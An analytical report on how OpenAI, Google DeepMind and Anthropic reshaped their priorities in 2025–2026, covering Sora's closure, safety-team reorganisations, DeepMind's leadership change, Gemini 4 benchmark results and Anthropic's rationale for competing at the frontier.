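The advertising delay is the most revealing item because OpenAI badly needed income. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* cited internal forecasts that the company would need about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable. Altman put off a new source of revenue to protect the popularity of a consumer product, a motive that has little to do with AGI. MacRumors pointed out that ads might have driven users to other chatbots. The decision is good evidence that rivalry could outweigh near-term revenue at OpenAI.

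The code red also had limited effects. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). But Altman had delayed several projects without ending any of them, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and was testing advertisements by March.

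### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

By March, Anthropic was the rival that worried OpenAI's executives. Its coding tools were winning over businesses. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications arm, told an all-hands meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to a Wall Street Journal report of 16 March quoted by Gizmodo. She called Anthropic's growth a "wake-up call", according to Rumage, and said that "fragmentation has been slowing us down". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were already choosing what to cut.

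On Tuesday 24 March, OpenAI announced the largest cut. It would close Sora and abandon its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI seems to have decided quickly to close Sora. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* notes that the company had published a guide to using Sora safely the day before. On the Monday evening, Disney employees met with OpenAI's staff to work on a Sora project, and learned of the closure half an hour after the meeting ended. Reuters's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who called it "a big rug-pull". Altman says he had warned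 Disney's former and current chief executives, which is compatible with their staff not knowing.

The closure also ended a December agreement under which Disney would license more than 200 characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, according to a source cited in Axios's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The lost investment was less than 1% of the roughly $120 billion OpenAI was raising from other investors at the time. OpenAI meant the closure to favour business customers, but it put a very big one at risk, which may have been the larger loss. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reported that Disney had also agreed to build products on OpenAI's models and give ChatGPT to its employees, and that the companies were re-evaluating those deals.

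### What a video app costs a lab

The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman describing OpenAI's business on a podcast: "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin." On this view, a free video costs OpenAI whatever the same chips could have earned elsewhere, and that cost can rise even if the app uses no more hardware. Brockman, OpenAI's president, estimates that the models released around December 2025 raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could handle from about 20% to about 80%. If he is roughly right, an hour of chip time became much more valuable that winter, and Sora became more expensive to keep while its audience was shrinking.

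There is no reliable public figure for how much compute Sora used. The most often repeated number, $1 million a day, comes from a Wall Street Journal sentence, quoted by Kotaku, in which one unnamed person says Sora was "losing" roughly that much. Several outlets have presented it as the computing bill, but a loss is total costs minus income, so it can't be converted into a number of chips.

Over a full year, the loss would equal only about 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, but it was large for the number of users. The app peaked at about a million daily users and fell below 500,000. If OpenAI was still losing $1 million a day by then, it was losing more than $2 a day on each user, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, had called the economics "completely unsustainable" in October, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

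*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* explains that a single video clip takes minutes to produce and far more processing than text or an image. The Sora team had proposed training another model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused. The existing model ranked 19th on a public leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, so catching up would have meant paying for new training runs on top of the cost of running the app. OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to Spud, its next major model, before it announced the closure.

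Brockman gave a technical reason for dropping video in particular. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that Sora's models are "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series. Improvements to a GPT model can carry over to coding, speech and images, because OpenAI builds all of these on the same technology, while improvements to video models mostly help only video. The company therefore kept image generation, even though, like video, it is popular entertainment and uses a lot of chips.

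Brockman ranked a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems above everything else, and said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two.

### Safety moves into the research organisation

Altman told staff about a reorganisation on the day of the Sora closure. He gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information. The safety teams moved into the research organisation under Chen, and the security teams into the scaling organisation under Brockman. The AI Daily Brief reported that Simo's applications arm was renamed "AGI Deployment". The new name did not bring the arm, which sells subscriptions and business software, any closer to AGI research.

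Security staff protect models and systems from theft and intrusion, so it makes sense for them to work with the people who build the computing infrastructure. Moving safety staff is more contentious.

The case for having safety researchers work beside the training teams is that much of what makes a model safe or unsafe happens during training. In that position, they can examine a model early, change what it is rewarded for and run experiments on the same hardware. If they first see it when it is nearly finished, they can do little except recommend a delay, after the company has spent months and a great deal of money.

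But Chen is now responsible for both the capabilities and the safety of the models. If a safety team wanted another month of tests, or chips that a training run was using, Chen would settle the dispute even though his own schedule would suffer, and the chief executive might never hear about it. Altman wasn't neutral either, since he has to raise money on the strength of new models, but his oversight at least let the safety teams reach him without going through the research managers.

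OpenAI had made a similar choice in 2024, after the leaders of its superalignment team resigned. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI moved its remaining researchers into the broader research arm, saying this was better than keeping them isolated. Holmes wrote at the time that critics had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to concentrate power under Altman. The 2026 change distances Altman from safety, so that complaint no longer applies, but the teams have not regained their independence from research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also broke up that seven-person team, created in 2024 to promote its mission, shortly before the March memo.

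Whether safety concerns can stop a training run is a better test than the organisation chart. They later did at least once, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

### OpenAI for Science and the April departures

On 3 April Simo began medical leave, and Lightcap gave up the chief operating officer's job to lead special projects. On 17 April three more executives announced they were leaving: Peebles; Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science; and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications.

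Weil's group, which was about seven months old, developed AI tools for scientists. OpenAI split it among its other teams, and a spokesperson told Quartz that the aim was to bring the work directly into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure. The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took over the group's research tool, Prism, which OpenAI had launched only in January.

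OpenAI kept working on science within its research teams after dissolving this project. It gave up the separate group and product for scientists, perhaps because its executives expected a sufficiently good general agent to serve scientists too. That would explain how the AGI goal could have driven the cut even though Altman had said in October that AI doing science was the coming ability that excited him most and his personal equivalent of the Turing test.

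The departures are weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the reorganisation. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* linked Weil's and Peebles's exits to the restructuring, but Narayanan said he wanted to take care of his parents. Executives also left the businesses that OpenAI was favouring. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, resigned in June, five months after returning to the company, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Lightcap was also leaving.

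### How well each explanation fits

OpenAI's decisions between December and April don't all point to the same motive.

| Decision | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing advertising | Competition with Google | The planned share listing |
| Closing the Sora app | Scarce compute; Anthropic's growth; the listing | None of the four |
| Refusing to train another video model | Scarce compute; a belief that GPT models lead to AGI | None of the four |
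| Moving Sora's researchers to robotics | The AGI goal | Anthropic's growth; the listing |
| Pausing "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic chats | The listing | Scarce compute, since it needed no new model |
| Moving Prism to the Codex team | Anthropic's growth | Scarce compute, since the team had about ten people |
| Buying TBPN, a technology talk show, in April | None of the four | Any general wish to avoid distractions |

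A shortage of compute is the best-supported explanation for the closures. Employees had complained about Sora's use of chips, and Altman said "it's always about compute". In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, Tangermann relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI closed the app to free capacity for coding and business products, rather than because of its losses or copyright problems. The shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI bought TBPN, a purchase Simo announced about two weeks after her warning about side quests became public, although the purchase is compatible with a shortage because a talk show needs little compute. A shortage also forces a company to cut something without determining whether it cuts its video app or its coding agents.

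Anthropic's success helps explain why coding came first. OpenAI had long trained models for programming competitions, so it wasn't simply copying a product it had ignored. Brockman admits that it was behind on making them useful in messy, real codebases, and says it got serious about this in mid-2025. By his account, this work began well before Simo's speech, and Anthropic's growth in early 2026 mainly made it urgent. Even so, OpenAI had rallied around its consumer chatbot in December, when Google was the threat, and around business software in March, when Anthropic was. Its commitment to AGI was the same in both months, so that commitment alone can't explain the shift.

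Altman said his beliefs about the technology had changed. He told the Mostly Human podcast that three or six months earlier he hadn't expected the next models and their agents to be so important, and he compared closing Sora to OpenAI's decision to end robotics and other promising projects to concentrate on GPT-3. He wanted the compute for "automated researchers and companies". An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company's focus would help it serve "enterprises and developers". Each speaker emphasized the benefit that suited the audience, but both statements can be true because a better coding agent helps OpenAI's researchers and its customers.

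The planned listing is the weakest of the four explanations for the closures as a whole. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* argued that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI sold shares to the public. That is plausible for Sora and more so for adult mode. But in early April The Information's *OpenAI’s Internal IPO Rift, SpaceX’s Uphill Starlink Mobile Battle, Tech’s Storytelling Boom* (2026) described growing tension between Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, over the date of the listing and the company's enormous cloud spending. Since top executives still disagreed about the listing, it is unlikely to have driven the other closures.

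OpenAI's decision to move Sora's researchers to simulating the physical world for robotics is the best evidence that it was pursuing AGI. Brockman described that work as "still a little bit in the research phase", and an executive who cared only about competing with Anthropic or preparing for the listing would have sent them to Codex. Keeping them off Codex was a modest sacrifice, because OpenAI had cancelled the expensive training runs for new video models, and keeping the team also kept skilled people away from competitors. But the move matches what Altman had said about world models and AGI in October, before he had any closure to justify.

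A shortage of chips probably forced OpenAI to choose between projects, and Anthropic's growth probably affected the timing most. The belief that GPT models lead to AGI then helped determine which research OpenAI kept. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes", and said that a company in this field has to make a bet.

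Peebles objected as he left OpenAI, arguing that research like Sora needs protection from a company's main product priorities. The technology analyst Evans (2026) objected on commercial grounds. He saw the side projects as experiments in finding "something more durable than a commodity model", and thought OpenAI still didn't know what its competitive advantage could be. In October, Altman had given a reason to take both objections seriously when he recalled that many people once thought ChatGPT had little to do with AGI.

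## Google DeepMind: broad research under pressure to lead on Gemini

For most of its history, DeepMind protected its researchers from product priorities, roughly as Peebles wanted for Sora. Google bought the London lab in 2014 for about $650 million but left it largely outside the product business, and the lab worked on many problems at once because it believed this would lead to AGI. Since 2023 the lab has also had to build Gemini, which Google uses in its search engine, cloud business and chatbot. In 2026 Gemini fell behind, and Google's leaders had to decide how much of the older approach they could keep.

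### Many lines of research as routes to AGI

DeepMind studied games because they suit research on general learning methods. A program can play millions of games quickly, and the score shows whether it has improved. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. A year later, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. MuZero was not given the rules, and learned to predict the results of its moves well enough to plan with them. Each program relied less on human knowledge than the one before, as a system must to handle situations nobody prepared it for.

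World models extend MuZero's idea from board games to physical surroundings. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. A language model learns from what people have written, while an agent in a simulated world can try things and learn from the results. If AGI requires that sort of practice, training ever larger models on text will not be enough. Brockman thinks text models will reach AGI anyway. If he is right, Google doesn't need world models to get there, though they may still be useful for robots.

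AlphaFold had a looser connection to AGI. DeepMind began the project in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and in 2020 the second version dominated the field's blind test. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had chosen a problem where it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded. AlphaFold has since produced more than 200 million predictions, and its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It showed that neural networks could solve a famous scientific problem, but that is different from making one system more general, and AlphaFold can't write a program or hold a conversation.

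DeepMind's spread of projects suits someone who, unlike OpenAI's Pachocki, doubts that scaling will produce the missing ideas. Its researchers also had a career reason to prefer small projects, according to a former DeepMind researcher interviewed in early 2023 and quoted in 94040's *Google*, a newsletter article by a former Google employee who owns the company's stock. The lab recruited from universities, where a scientist's reputation depends on being the first or last author of a paper. Only two people can have those places, so researchers favored teams of two or three. A project with 50 people was unheard of until shortly before this researcher left.

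A former senior Google engineer, quoted in the same article from a report in WIRED, remembered DeepMind differently, as "an army, highly efficient under a single general". Both descriptions could be accurate, since AlphaFold had a leader and a target while the speculative projects had neither. Building a frontier language model requires the centrally directed organization the engineer described, with most of its people working on that one project.

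### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. Researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google's research division, which included Brain, then trained the language models LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind separately trained Gopher and Chinchilla.

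Google had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It presented a version of LaMDA at its developer conference that May but held back a public release, partly because the answers fell far below the standard it set for its search engine, according to a former LaMDA product manager cited in 94040. Google's initial lag therefore came mostly from a product decision, and a narrower research programme would not have prevented it.

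On 20 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai merged the labs as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Hassabis wrote in the announcement that the company needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions" (Google DeepMind, 2023). Pichai promised "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" (Fortune, 2023).

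Dean, who became chief scientist, told Fortune (2024) that the combined unit had a better set of ideas and could "pool the compute so that we focus on training one large-scale effort", namely Gemini. Two models that each train on half of the available chips will usually both be weaker than one that trains on all of them, so scarce compute explains why Google merged the labs instead of telling both to hurry. The timing suggests that competition from OpenAI prompted the merger, since the labs had duplicated each other's work for years without Google doing much about it.

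Google continued to consolidate in April 2024, when it moved more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited earlier changes with "smarter compute allocation". That October he also moved in the team behind the Gemini app, which brought researchers closer to users and made a consumer product part of their job. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Competition gives Google a good reason to do this, since OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer that Google's researchers had published. But the restrictions give scientists who joined DeepMind to make a name through papers less reason to stay.

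By November 2025 the merger looked like a success. Gemini 3 was good enough to prompt the code red at OpenAI, and Google had built it while DeepMind continued its research on proteins, weather and simulated worlds.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its dates

Google remained among the leaders in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). At its developer conference in May, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released the model in August.

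Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counted three missed deadlines. She spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee, all anonymous. Google had meanwhile released three smaller Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told her that the strongest of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

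The three engineers blamed the delays on the low priority Google had given coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Anthropic and OpenAI were building coding agents at the time, and later used the same technology in tools for people who don't program. Google's spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

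Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* cites company sources who attributed the delay partly to low morale. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on many departures from the reinforcement learning teams and "poor compute allocation", and called DeepMind "no longer a frontier lab". These explanations are compatible with the engineers' account, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding.

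Google had begun to act before the summer. Earlier in 2026, it assigned Jumper and Jonas Adler, another of AlphaFold's creators, to a "Code Strike" team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in 94040. Jumper left for Anthropic in June. The 94040 article argues that Nobel laureates are a poor fit for debugging a model's code. That may be unfair to Jumper, but the assignment doesn't seem to have used his greatest strengths.

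In 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the Gemini researchers that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and urged them to work longer hours. By August 2026, one engineer had told Nolan that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that people burn out under constant "crunch time". The engineer had often seen Brin working hands-on but had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and covered the working hours of both London and California. Many employees were also angry about an April contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Four people's accounts can't establish the mood of an organisation as large as DeepMind, but Google agreed with them at least about coding.

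### The leadership change of 5 August

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams that build the Gemini app and developer tools. DeepMind no longer has a chief executive, which the engineers Nolan interviewed saw as a loss of independence. Google replied that the unit would keep separate leadership and control over its research.

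Google published the memos from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI "is close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Pichai said he wanted Google to "stay focused on the AI frontier" and to shape the future of AGI and science. He presented these as two jobs, describing what Hassabis would do under the heading "AGI and science" and discussing models, downloads and areas that needed improvement under "Google DeepMind".

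According to 94040, this meant that Pichai would not bet the company on reaching the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction, but that Hassabis could keep pursuing it while everyone else worked on Gemini. Kavukcuoglu, however, told staff that his primary focus was delivering "our ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI", so he at least treats Gemini as the way to reach AGI. The division of authority is more informative than either man's wording. Hassabis will study AGI with a few direct collaborators, according to the Cyprus Mail, while the teams that would have to build it report to Kavukcuoglu.

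Revenue was probably part of the reason for choosing Kavukcuoglu. A source told Reuters, according to the Cyprus Mail, that senior executives at Google Cloud, the company's main AI revenue business, welcomed his appointment. He had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* notes that Google did not attribute the change to delayed models. Its employees suspected a connection, and one told Nolan that when something isn't working, Google usually responds with a reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

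Dean announced his departure the same day, after almost 27 years at Google. Google called the timing a coincidence. He left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him. Dean and Vinyals had co-led Gemini with Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in June, so the project had lost three of its leaders in about two months. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

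Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. A founder has reasons to say this about a new venture, but Dean had little need for a better job. Automating AI research is also important to a company that wants AGI, and OpenAI had made that work its first priority. Dean evidently thought he could pursue it more freely outside Google.

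### What crowded out what

Some observers think Google lost its lead because of DeepMind's long-term research. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in 94040, suggested after the May conference that Google trailed in coding because its research team had other priorities, and noted that Hassabis was barely on stage. The entrepreneur Dan Shipper similarly argued in an August post quoted by Axios that Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis considered research directions such as world models more important to his long-term goal.

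This explanation depends on what Google prioritised over coding in 2025, and the engineer who described that period named search and chat. Search is Google's oldest business, and chat is where it had just lost to ChatGPT. Neither has much to do with world models. Google seems to have prepared for a competition over chatbots when the next one would be over agents that write software. Thompson may still be right about Hassabis's attention, which is limited just as computing power is. But in November, a few months earlier, Gemini 3 had led the field under the same chief executive, when DeepMind's research was equally broad. Anyone who blames that breadth has to explain why it did no harm then.

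Others have the opposite worry, that competition over Gemini is crowding out research Google will need for AGI. They can point to the Financial Times' report at the end of July that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The Next Web relayed that nearly a quarter of the people who wrote the original AlphaFold paper had left the company. According to The Decoder, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said the lab had spent nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds systems on top of Gemini to help scientists and eventually to automate parts of their work.

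The breakup of the AlphaFold team is a weaker example of competition displacing research than it looks. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the team's moves had happened more than a year earlier, well before the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Moult found the breakup unsurprising because the project had achieved what DeepMind set out to do, although biologists still can't reliably predict how proteins change shape as they work. A specialised protein program would also never have become AGI by itself. World models would be a better test of whether competition is displacing research that AGI needs, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced any cut to them. Pichai praised the unit's recent advances in robotics.

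Still, DeepMind moved AlphaFold's creators to a coding team and made the person most committed to long-term research an adviser. It could also slow its work on world models without cancelling it, for example by giving the project fewer chips each quarter. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its compute.

OpenAI had already broken up its science group in April, so DeepMind's shift towards systems based on Gemini also reduces the variety of approaches across the industry. Each company may have good reasons for its decision, but if language models turn out to lack something essential, fewer well-funded researchers will be looking for it.

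On the available evidence, competition explains more of DeepMind's troubles than long-term research does. Google concentrated on the wrong contest in 2025, then moved people from other work to catch up. Its position didn't clearly require such haste. Hill-Smith told Nolan that winning on model quality is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google has its own chips, cloud service and popular products, and could do very well without the best model. Pichai reorganised the unit around the frontier anyway. Reaching AGI and protecting Google's cloud business, which needs a model that programmers want to use, would both be reasons to do so.

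### Gemini 4 and who deserves the credit

Google recovered within weeks. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users, its first model above the small Flash class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it at 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and took first place with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

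Argon seems to vindicate the reorganisation, as some commentators had predicted, but Hassabis and the departing Gemini leaders have a claim to some of the credit. Siegler, in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, thought the departures might ultimately help Gemini. However, Argon came out only eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, and developers usually need months to prepare, train and test a frontier model. Google had said before the change that it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised its progress in the memo in which he stepped aside.

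Kavukcuoglu wasn't new to the job either. He had been chief technology officer and chief AI architect, and Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with him and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". One engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. If so, the August announcement partly formalised an existing arrangement. Under that arrangement, Google had missed its deadlines and begun Gemini 4. The push on coding also began before August, with the Code Strike team.

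Carbon's first place rests on a lead of one or two points, and a lead that small depends heavily on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index on 27 October, the day before Carbon appeared. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had been level on the old version, but Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 50 and 57 on the new one. The change of tests therefore moved the gap between the same two models by seven points, far more than Carbon's lead. The new tests didn't favour Google, since Argon came out worse on them.

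Much of Carbon's lead probably came from how rarely it guesses when it doesn't know a fact, which Artificial Analysis counts for 5% of the index. Carbon guessed in 11% of such cases, while its two closest rivals each guessed in 50%. If Artificial Analysis scores this by subtracting the rate from 100, the difference is worth almost two points, about as much as Carbon's whole lead. This trait is useful, but Google had reorganised to improve coding, and Carbon still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. Only selected users had access to Carbon.

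Google didn't hold first place for long. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which placed third overall. It did better at coding, scoring 59 to Fable 5.2's 58 at less than half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of professional tasks and called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

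The new management can more plausibly take credit for the pace of releases. Google released four models in seven weeks after failing for months to finish one. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon only four weeks later, and the further training and release decisions behind that gain could well date from after 5 August. But several quick releases may draw on the same long pretraining effort, so the first good test of DeepMind under Kavukcuoglu will be a model whose pretraining began after he took charge.

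## Anthropic: a safety mission pursued at the frontier, in rivalry with OpenAI

By 2026, OpenAI and Google were both trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding, although Anthropic had once said it did not want to speed AI up. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Given that concern, they needed a good reason to build another frontier developer.

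### The case for competing

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for Claude. Taken together with *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement the company published in March 2023, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. Much of the research that could make such AI safe needs frontier models.
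3. A frontier developer can influence how its rivals behave and what the law requires.
4. So a company that takes the dangers seriously does more good by competing than by staying out.

The conclusion also assumes that adding a strong competitor doesn't make everyone hurry too much. If it does, the lost time could outweigh the gains from safety research. This is the main objection to Anthropic's existence, and it also affects how strongly the other premises support the conclusion.

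Others were already building powerful AI in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, and DeepMind had been working towards AGI for a decade. But the claim that powerful AI is "coming anyway" could mean that it will arrive eventually or that it will arrive on about the same date whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic needs something close to the stronger claim, because a few more years of preparation might be worth more than one more careful company. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they help to make it true. Anthropic concedes part of this in its constitution, writing that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It replies that abstaining would not produce such a civilisation.

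The premise about research is easier to defend. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers appear only in very capable systems and that some remedies work only on models that can already reason well. One such remedy is its constitutional AI method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Still, researchers can study a frontier model without owning one, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic, though METR needed the company's permission. Anthropic also redacted what it described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A critic could conclude that the law should guarantee outsiders access. Anthropic could answer that no such law existed in 2021, and that its own researchers don't need a rival's consent.

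Anthropic calls the effect it hopes to have on competitors a "race to the top". Its best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic has since loosened the policy. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic was not solely responsible, since the British government was also asking developers for such policies. In December 2026 Anthropic followed OpenAI, when Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss because OpenAI had published its own.

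Anthropic has also tried to influence the law. It supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and called the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold one tenth as high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Asking for a rule that would bind its own company more tightly is a sign of good faith, but a modest one, because large companies can afford to comply and the lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors.

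But rivals copy Anthropic's products as well as its safety practices. OpenAI and Google both hurried to match its coding tools. If a frontier developer influences its rivals, its commercial success will also push them to go faster.

### What Anthropic has said about advancing the frontier

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research. In *Core Views* it explained that it generally doesn't publish work on capabilities "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT, and said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would reveal less about what was possible.

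Anthropic presented a more ambitious plan to investors. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, it proposed a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The two positions are compatible if a company plans to stay level with the frontier without advancing it, but that is hard to do when every developer responds to the best model on sale. The prediction also gave Anthropic a reason to try to be first.

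In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people who worked on AI safety said they had understood from the company's leaders that it would not push the frontier. Whatever its leaders said in private, *Core Views* expressed only a wish about the rate of progress, which is much harder to enforce than a promise to stay behind the frontier.

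By 2026, three years after saying it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress, Anthropic was writing openly about its part in accelerating it. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold when capabilities progress, or it expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

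Anthropic now holds that the whole industry should be able to slow down together. Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which leaves room for it under human supervision. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus shows that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The company's founding argument supports this policy, since a safety-minded company that slowed down alone would fall behind and lose the influence it competes for. The same argument also gives Anthropic a reason to continue at almost any level of risk, provided its rivals seem worse.

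### How the rivalry has changed timing

The best evidence for the main objection comes from the months when Anthropic was holding Claude back. In late 2022 OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. In February 2023, the New York Times had described a similar two-week rush.

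Anthropic held back its model, as a cautious developer is supposed to, but word of it still led OpenAI to hurry the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT then prompted Google's first code red and contributed to the merger of the company's two AI labs. Holding back a release may therefore do little to slow a race if competitors know or suspect what a company has built.

OpenAI already had the underlying model and had worked on making it converse, so it would probably have released a chatbot within months even without Anthropic's. Google had LaMDA, and some other company might have gone first. Anthropic's chatbot seems to have brought forward OpenAI's release, and perhaps the investment boom with it, by weeks or months, but the episode is much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive years sooner.

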